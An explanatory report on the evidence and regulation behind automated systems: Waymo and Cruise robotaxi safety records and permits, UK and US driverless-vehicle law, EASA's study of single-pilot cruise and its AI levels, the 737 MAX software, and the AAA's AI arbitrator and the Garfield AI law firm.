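Human drivers cause few deaths per mile, which makes it hard to show that a machine causes fewer. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing a 20% improvement would take far more driving, 5 billion miles according to a RAND estimate cited in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

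Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone could not establish that driverless cars were safe before their public release. A regulator who first demanded proof about death rates would wait indefinitely, because only a large public fleet can drive enough miles to provide it. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Cars that go into service early might improve faster and save more lives overall, but a bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry. In practice, regulators have compromised by letting the cars operate more widely based on evidence about less serious crashes, which happen often enough to measure.

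### Waymo's crash record

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals include chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human rate.

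| Crashes involving | Human drivers, expected | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so the main doubts concern the human benchmark. Waymo builds it from police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because its taxis spend much of their time in dense districts with more crashes. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes a San Francisco study in which the expected human crash rate on the streets a commercial fleet used was over 30% above the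 county's average.

Waymo also raises its estimate of the injury crash rate for human drivers, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmark is not adjusted for time of day because of a lack of data on when people drive.

The average driver may also be too low a standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, partly addresses this. Injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models.

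The IIHS made an independent comparison, although it still depended on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021–2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Collision Repair Mag reports that this left 64 crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, against 900,509 in about 222 billion miles driven by humans. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower, with an interval of roughly 60% to 75% if the human rate is again treated as exact. It was only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample of about 555,000 miles was too small to be informative.

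Deciding which minor bumps a person would have reported takes judgement. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard. The model classified 26.8% of the crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS count. If the same difference applied to Waymo's 64 crashes, the reduction would still be about 61%, down from 68%.

Jang also examined how empty cars affect injury rates. About half of driverless crashes involve a driverless car with no occupant to injure. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people in cars to injure benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving, and the benefit would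 shrink if the cars carried passengers more often.

Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen by as much as crashes that cause injuries. This suggests that empty cars explain little of the overall reduction, even if they explain much of the drop in harm per crash.

Waymo's results were least impressive for rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, where human drivers would have had 169. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. In Jang's data, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. The human drivers behind them may have been following too closely, but a car that brakes abruptly can also provoke these crashes. Federal regulators investigated Cruise, a rival company that General Motors owned, for inappropriate hard braking,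 and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall. Jang found no sign of abrupt braking in how the driverless cars were moving at impact. California's new braking reports might have helped to settle the question, but they don't cover cars under deployment permits.

### Whether the record covers deaths

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation. However, the death rate for human drivers has risen slightly since that calculation, which reduces the distance required. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which Scanlon and colleagues report, the requirement is 250 million miles, and Waymo has passed it.

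But both figures assume no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo did not cause that crash, but the comparison has to include it because the human figures also include crashes that drivers did not cause. *Automated Driving System Safety* proposes a method for records with up to ten fatal crashes, using the upper limit of the plausible rate. With one death, the standard calculation requires about 435 million miles to match the 1.09 rate, and with two, about 580 million. Companies had reported two deaths to federal regulators by June 2026. If both were in crashes involving Waymo's cars, its true rate could still be about twice the human rate.

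The national death rate is also a poor comparison for Waymo's driving, because it includes rural highways and freeways. The 271.3 million miles combine many versions of the software, so a new version could be worse without changing the overall results much. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. The mileage does support a claim about serious injuries, and a system that avoids 95% of serious crashes will probably avoid many fatal ones too. Waymo's simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, also suggest this, but the company ran them itself.

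### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to run paid taxis in San Francisco around the clock. City officials had warned for months about driverless cars blocking streets, but the decision belonged to the state. Within days Cruise cars froze at intersections, obstructed emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV, which could not then impose any penalty lighter than suspension, persuaded the company to halve its fleet.

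On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it then tried to pull over, a fallback meant to make a faulty car safe. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet, adding to her injuries.

The DMV said the video Cruise showed its officials the next day ended at the first stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A later investigation by the company's own lawyers found that staff had tried to play regulators the full video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging, even though officials might have missed it. The DMV received the complete video on 13 October and suspended both of Cruise's driverless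 permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later.

Cruise never regained its driverless permits. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and the next month General Motors announced that it would stop funding the taxi business. The DMV acted fairly quickly once it had the video, but that took 11 days, during which the cars continued to carry passengers. When a regulator relies on a company's account of a crash, a dishonest account can delay its response. Taking the cars off the road was otherwise easy because San Francisco still had plenty of human drivers to take over the trips.

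### Correction without withdrawal

Waymo has had failures too, but has kept its permission to operate while fixing them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

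Waymo explained that its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The power cut produced so many requests at once that the staff fell behind. Referring decisions to staff can therefore work when one car needs help but fail when the whole fleet needs it for the same reason. Crash figures don't capture these failures, even if a stationary car holds up an ambulance. Waymo updated the software, and since July 2026 California has required companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Companies must also tell the DMV when several of their cars get stuck at the same time.

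Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses and federal regulators had opened an investigation. Such a recall usually means sending new software to the cars, so the fleet can stay in service. This is quick when the fix works, but schools in Austin reported further violations after Waymo had already updated its software to prevent them. Under California's new rules, the DMV could keep cars with a similar problem off the road during school hours until the company showed that the fix worked.

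### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers England, Scotland and Wales, requires ministers to write safety principles meant to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make roads safer overall. This is a stricter comparison than Waymo's, because a careful and competent driver is sober and paying attention. Waymo has built a model of such a driver to test its software, but it can't calculate a real crash rate for one because nobody records how many miles people drive while fully attentive. Even if careful drivers had half as many serious crashes as average drivers, they would have had about 29 over the distance Waymo has driven, compared with Waymo's three.

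The Act also sets out who is responsible. Each authorised vehicle must have a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat of a car that is driving itself is a "user in charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way it drives. The user must still be fit to drive and take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. A car that needs nobody in charge must have a licensed operator. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a self-driving car and can try to recover the money from the company at fault.

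Regulators will be able to fine the company, order changes, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. It will be a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. California suspended Cruise's permits for misrepresentation, but the British law would also expose individual managers to prosecution. Much of this is untested. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026.

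### Federal law in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal statute. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets vehicle standards and can order recalls, while states decide who or what may drive. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a driverless car that meets the ordinary equipment standards doesn't need federal approval of its driving ability. This makes state rules, which differ, very important. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports public wariness and lawsuits as driverless trucks move from testing to regular use.

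In July 2026 the US federal government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In September the US Department of Transportation announced a national strategy for automated vehicles, promising both to prioritise safety and to "cut red tape" (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). Garner-Bunch (2026), in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*, describes the strategy as a clearer path from limited deployments to broader use, including for trucks.

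Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but not how far their vehicles drive. Only Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates. IIHS president David Harkey said that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, also want developers to release their mileage. California's new rules will require every permit holder to report its mileage, which should eventually allow the state's regulators to compare different companies' cars.

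## Airliner cockpits and the second pilot

Airliners have flown themselves for most of each trip for decades, yet two pilots still sit at the controls. In the 1950s, a long-haul crew could also include a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better equipment replaced those three jobs one at a time, and by the 1980s new airliners needed only two people in the cockpit. Manufacturers have since asked European regulators to consider leaving one pilot alone for part of the flight. In 2025 the regulators concluded that nobody could yet show that one pilot would be as safe as two, and they paused work on the idea.

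### What the autopilot leaves to the crew

An autopilot holds the height, heading and speed the pilots have set, or follows a route they have entered into the aircraft's computer. With automatic control of engine power, it can fly from shortly after take-off until the approach, and at suitably equipped airports it can land in fog. It follows rules that engineers wrote in advance and does not learn from data. The pilots taxi, take off, talk to air traffic control, and decide whether to go around a storm or divert to another airport. One of them, the pilot flying, controls the aircraft by hand or through the autopilot. The other, the pilot monitoring, usually handles the radio and checks what the pilot flying does.

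An autopilot disconnects when it loses information it needs, so the crew may get the aircraft back just when something has gone wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, who must then watch the machine and take over when it fails.

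People are bad at the first duty, keeping watch. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The second duty, taking over, depends on skills that fade without use, and the Polish colonoscopy study may have measured this effect in doctors. It also depends on knowing the current state of the system, which an operator who has only been watching needs time to work out. The machine can make this harder by compensating for a growing fault until it no longer can, and by then the operator needs more skill than the normal job required.

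Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the most spending on training. She suggested giving operators regular periods of manual control, or simulator practice where that was impossible, but pointed out that simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults.

Air France flight 447 is the standard example from aviation. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people. A few minutes after the captain left two co-pilots in the cockpit and went to rest, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The flight-control computers also dropped the protection that normally prevents a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

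The aircraft was otherwise working, and valid speed readings returned within about a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose and the engine power roughly where they were, they would probably have flown on safely. Instead the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet, slowed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. Later the warning became misleading, because the computers rejected the sensor data at very low measured speeds and silenced the warning. It stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall and came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he could not work out what was happening either. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board.

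French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable speed readings there. Autopilots normally fly that part of a trip, so the pilots had little chance to learn these skills at work. This fits Bainbridge's argument closely. The accident also weakens the case that a second pilot is a sufficient safeguard, because this aircraft had two pilots in the cockpit and then three, and none of them identified the stall in time.

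### Flying alone while a colleague sleeps

European rules require two pilots on every jet airliner. During cruise, one of them may already nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, and then has 20 minutes to wake up fully before taking control. On the longest flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that the crew can sleep in turns. Under the manufacturers' proposal, known as extended minimum-crew operations, there would be only two pilots, and one would leave the cockpit to sleep while the other flew alone for two to two and a half hours with the autopilot on. A possible later step was to have a single pilot for the whole flight.

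The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's flight-safety rules, commissioned a study of whether one pilot in the cockpit during cruise could be as safe as two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

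The most obvious danger is that the lone pilot falls ill. Medical screening can't predict more than half of such events. A second pilot can notice closing eyes, sweating or strange inputs, and can ask a question. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacity, the other pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a second pilot at detecting incapacity. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average to be noticed. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew at all.

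The pilot might also fall asleep, with no second pilot in the cockpit to wake them. During the solo stretch in the simulator, pilots were bored throughout, 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly nodded off. Many pilots in the survey had fallen asleep on real flights or seen a colleague do so.

Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, so the procedure in the experiments kept the woken pilot out of the flying and the decisions for a fixed time. Most participants found this hard to obey, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stand by during an emergency. Some emergencies also leave no time to recover. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people have about 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act effectively for lack of oxygen. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening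 and put on a mask.

On an ordinary flight, workload caused less trouble than these hazards, and pilots in one experiment rated it as comfortable or lower. Workload could become high after a complicated failure, although crews varied widely. In a medical emergency, pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited.

Cross-checking was harder to replace. One pilot dealing with a sick passenger chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot came back and they reviewed the decision together. Software can do some predictable checks, such as whether an entered value makes sense, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural substitute for a colleague who questions a decision.

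The study also considered toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits to the toilet, and the solo period in the experiments lasted 150 minutes, with the pilot strapped in.

Some results were more favourable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted solo stretch as after normal flight. But the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, so the test left out the most dangerous minutes. The sleep experiment had few participants and did not detect an effect of grogginess on performance, although earlier research had found one.

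### What the finding did and did not settle

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It did not conclude that solo cruising is more dangerous. The manufacturers had described functions such as monitoring the pilot's alertness, but had not told the researchers in detail how their systems worked, so nobody could estimate how well these functions would replace a second pilot. Because EASA put the burden of proof on the companies asking for the change, this uncertainty counted against them.

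The benefit was uncertain too. Manufacturers hoped to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but Rutten and colleagues, assuming that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same, expected new equipment and training costs and no real savings. Airlines might save money if regulators also allowed two pilots to work longer shifts, but that would raise a further question about fatigue.

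Pilots' unions welcomed the result. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots across Europe, said that the key finding "could not be clearer", FLYER reported. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, went further than the study, arguing that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for a missing one "without compromising safety". IFALPA may prove right, but the study examined existing cockpits and can't rule out every future design. The unions also have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft.

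AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) links the pause to strong union opposition and reports that Airbus was expected to continue its research. Union pressure may have mattered, but the timetable was already slipping. In an earlier roadmap, EASA had considered single-pilot airliners possible by 2030 and fully autonomous ones by 2035, according to Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*. In January 2025, months before the study came out, EASA postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, 2025).

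EASA now wants manufacturers to prove the new equipment in cockpits that still have two pilots. An airline could run a drowsiness-detection system for years alongside the second pilot and compare which detected problems first. Passengers would keep their existing protection. But because a second pilot would be present, the trial wouldn't show how pilots behave when they are alone for two hours, so regulators would still need other evidence before removing a pilot.

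### Europe's levels for AI

The solo-cruise proposal concerned crew size. EASA has a separate scheme for the authority of AI systems, which covers air traffic control, maintenance and drones as well as cockpits. Its levels are based on who makes decisions and carries them out, whereas SAE's levels for cars are based on who must respond to a problem. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA described three main levels.

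| Level | What the AI does | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | Improves what a person perceives (1A) or helps them choose an action (1B) | The person, who makes every decision and carries out every action |
| 2: human–AI teaming | Can choose and carry out actions, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B), while a person oversees it and can override it | The person |
| 3: advanced automation | Decides and acts with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with nobody involved (3B) | Still to be settled |

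A later version adds a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information in the background, with no link to a decision.

At Level 2 the AI gains authority, but accountability does not shift to it. A pilot could have to answer for an action that the software selected and completed in a second, which is Bainbridge's problem again. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) accepted that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It advised authorities to ask whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Its framework also includes de-skilling among the risks to assess (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

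The European Cockpit Association would stop before Level 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it argued that people must remain the "sole decision-making authority" and warned against granting AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Yet some airliners' autopilots already fly collision-avoidance manoeuvres without waiting for the pilot to steer. The association's stronger point is that engineers checking conventional software can trace its behaviour back to written requirements, but a system trained on examples may respond to an unfamiliar situation in a way that no requirement describes.

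EASA published its first rule proposal on AI on 10 November 2025, partly to apply the EU's AI Act to aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reports that the proposal covers assistance and human–AI teaming, so it leaves out Level 3. Companies would have to set each system's operating limits, show that its training and test data represent the conditions within those limits, and monitor it in service. The system could not keep learning while in use, so that the software in flight remained the version its developers had tested. They would have to train any new version offline and put it through a documented change process.

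The agency also limits what AI may control at first. Aviation engineers grade components from A to E by how much harm a failure could cause, with A for catastrophic failures. Under the 2024 guidance, EASA would initially accept no machine learning in components graded A or B, and would accept systems that learn from unlabelled data only in those graded D. The first approvals may therefore be modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected them to be for software that warns pilots they may run off the end of a runway, followed by software that spots other aircraft.

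A second rule proposal is meant to connect these general requirements to the existing rules for each part of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA was moving toward such domain-specific requirements in September 2026. Level 3 is further off. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance exploring operations where the human user is remote or absent, and took comments until August.

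According to mefby's blog summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would let a separate automated system do the monitoring in place of a human at Level 3. It would also let an AI that makes flying safer overall qualify for a grade one step less strict, except where a failure could be catastrophic. The second provision corrects a bias, since certification has traditionally counted the harm from a system's failures but not the accidents it prevents. But it also gives applicants a reason to overestimate the benefit.

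### The software in the Boeing 737 MAX

Grading a component by the harm it could do works only if the grade is right. The grade was wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. The software involved did not use machine learning.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

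Boeing first designed the software for rare high-speed manoeuvres, where it could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During development the company extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The software could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, so repeated activations could add up.

Boeing's safety analysis rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. The milder rating allowed Boeing to let MCAS depend on one sensor. The pilots were in effect the backup, but most did not know MCAS existed.

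Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), partly to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about the software's extension to low speeds.

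On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The FAA then ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond, but let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

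The next crash came less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced the same fault soon after take-off. They switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the instructions advised, but at high speed they had too little time and strength to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

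China grounded the MAX the next day, and other countries followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March and kept it out of service for 20 months. Before lifting the order, the FAA required Boeing to make MCAS compare readings from both sensors, act only once for each event, and never push the nose down harder than the pilots could counteract by pulling back on the controls. It also required the simulator training that Boeing had tried to avoid.

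## Arbitration, courts and legal advice

Aviation regulators learn from crashes, which are obvious. A wrong legal decision is harder to recognise, because the losing side would often have objected to a correct one too. Lawyers therefore argue less about how often an AI system makes mistakes than about who should make the decision and who is responsible for it.

AI has come closest to doing a judge's job in arbitration, where two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute and courts enforce the result with very little review. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers such cases, introduced an "AI arbitrator", which drafts the decision for a human arbitrator to finalise. At launch the service took only two-party construction disputes that both sides were willing to argue on documents alone, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator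 Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). This excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Mayer Brown (2025) reported that the AAA had trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards (arbitrators' decisions).

### From consent to award

Suppose a drywall subcontractor wants $12,000 from a builder for extra work, and the builder says it never approved the work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the subcontractor files online and pays $2,500. The builder has ten business days to accept the process. If it refuses, the AAA refunds the fee and, where the contract calls for AAA arbitration, moves the case to its ordinary procedure. If it accepts, both sides have consented "to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision in the case".

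The subcontractor has ten business days to submit its argument and evidence, the builder has ten to answer, and the subcontractor has ten more to reply. A counterclaim costs another $2,500 and can add a fourth round. The AI summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and both sides can comment on the summaries. This step is partly meant to address a common complaint from losing parties, that the arbitrator never understood their case. It can also catch a plain misreading, such as a $4,000 invoice recorded as $400, before anyone relies on it.

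The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the AAA removes that person and the AI picks another.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the human arbitrator's work in three steps. The arbitrator first reviews and edits the AI's summaries of the key issues, then comments on its analysis of them, and finally receives a draft award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final version, which is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments. The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

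The AAA tells the public that its AI does not decide cases, although its rules refer to the AI's "preliminary decision". Formally, this is prior review, but much depends on how closely the arbitrator reads the file. The $2,500 covers both the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. At $400 an hour, it would pay for just over six hours of reading and writing, even if the AAA kept nothing. The arbitrator also works from the AI's account of the issues, and in the mammogram experiment wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists.

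A month before the launch, a commenter on the website of ACRGNY, a New York association for conflict resolution, raised a similar worry. The human arbitrator would have to check the AI's reading against the documents, the commenter wrote, and might still fear that it had missed something. The commenter asked whether the parties could help by commenting on the draft award, but the AAA's procedure does not allow this. The AAA could address part of the concern by publishing how often its arbitrators reverse a draft's outcome, or by testing them with drafts that contain planted errors.

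After the award, either side has ten business days to ask for corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator can't reconsider the decision. Parties who use the rules also agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for anything connected with the case. Cautious parties can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory.

### Use and results since the launch

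By March 2026, four months after its launch, the AI arbitrator had issued no awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributed this partly to the fact that both sides must agree to use it. A builder that owes money usually gains from delay, so it has little reason to choose a faster procedure.

The AAA has since opened the service to commercial disputes, still only for two-party cases decided on documents alone. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the AAA expects to extend it to consumer and employment cases eventually. The AAA's page for the service advertises savings but doesn't give the number of cases or awards, so a company deciding whether to use it can't learn there how the service did in construction cases.

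The advertised savings also deserve some caution. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), a fact sheet from the month before the launch, attributed 20–25% faster resolution and at least 35% lower costs to "early testing". The current page gives the same numbers as "early results". The AAA has also said that cases can take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. Its deadlines allow much longer. If both sides use every day allowed, the builder's acceptance and the three rounds of documents take eight weeks, before anyone has commented on a summary or drafted an award.

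### Garfield AI

In England, the law firm Garfield AI uses software to help people and small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorised the firm in 2025. The process took eight months, during which the SRA examined the product, the people and the risks, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*.

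Co-founder Philip Young told the Law Gazette that the client supplies the facts, and the software drafts a letter to the debtor and sends it back to the client to check. If the debtor still doesn't pay, the software can prepare the court claim. It needs the client's approval for every step, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) doesn't let it propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The SRA also required closer oversight of claims during the launch phase.

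Client approval is a good way to catch factual mistakes but not legal ones. A freelancer knows whether she did the work and sent the invoice, but probably not whether a claim form meets the court's requirements. The solicitors therefore have to catch legal mistakes, and the ban on case law removes one kind that the client would be least able to spot. The ban probably does little harm in a simple debt claim, which usually depends on a contract and some unpaid invoices. A larger gap is that Garfield doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. A client with a hopeless claim could approve every step and lose the court fees.

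Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant, recovered £7,000 in unpaid fees after a three-hour hearing, and the judge dismissed her client's counterclaim, according to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*. She told Computer Weekly that she had expected recovering the money to be too stressful, expensive and slow. The Law Society of Ireland's *First litigation win for AI law firm* (2026) reports that the software generated the early letters and the court papers, but that the firm instructed a human barrister shortly before the trial. The win is evidence, from a single case, that the software can prepare a claim well enough for a barrister to argue it.

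Conventional law firms answer to the same regulator when they rely on faulty AI output. Pinsent Masons, a large firm, referred itself to the SRA in 2026 after it misled the High Court by relying on AI search results, according to Slaughter and May. In a contested claim, an opponent and a judge can also find a law firm's mistakes. But only one person reviews the AI arbitrator's draft for mistakes, and that person has never heard the parties argue about them.

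### Two challenges to arbitrators' awards

In each of the two best-known court challenges, the losing side accused a human arbitrator of using AI without telling anyone. Neither case involved the AAA's AI arbitrator.

The first was *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a challenge to an award in favour of Valve, which runs the video-game store Steam. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the arguments. LaPaglia objected that the award contained facts nobody had put in evidence, including a claim that Roblox, a children's game platform, was succeeding with horror elements. His lawyer's clerk had asked ChatGPT about that paragraph, and ChatGPT answered that an AI had probably written it. Valve replied that this was the only supposed evidence of AI use in a 27-page award, and that LaPaglia's own filing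 attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that does not contain it.

In December 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the case because no more than $75,000 was at stake, too little for her court to hear it. She did not rule on whether the arbitrator had used AI, or whether that would have mattered. ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence of who wrote a paragraph. The stray facts are a better ground for complaint, whoever wrote them. The AAA's rules for AI-led cases forbid both the AI and the human to consider anything outside the parties' submissions.

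The Quebec Superior Court did address the AI question in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The case concerned a care home that wanted about C$1.2 million from the public health service for beds it had kept available. The health service refused in 2021. The home's association gave formal notice of the dispute almost three years later, although the contract allowed 90 days. The arbitrator, whom the parties had chosen from a list of ten, heard half a day of argument and dismissed the claim as late.

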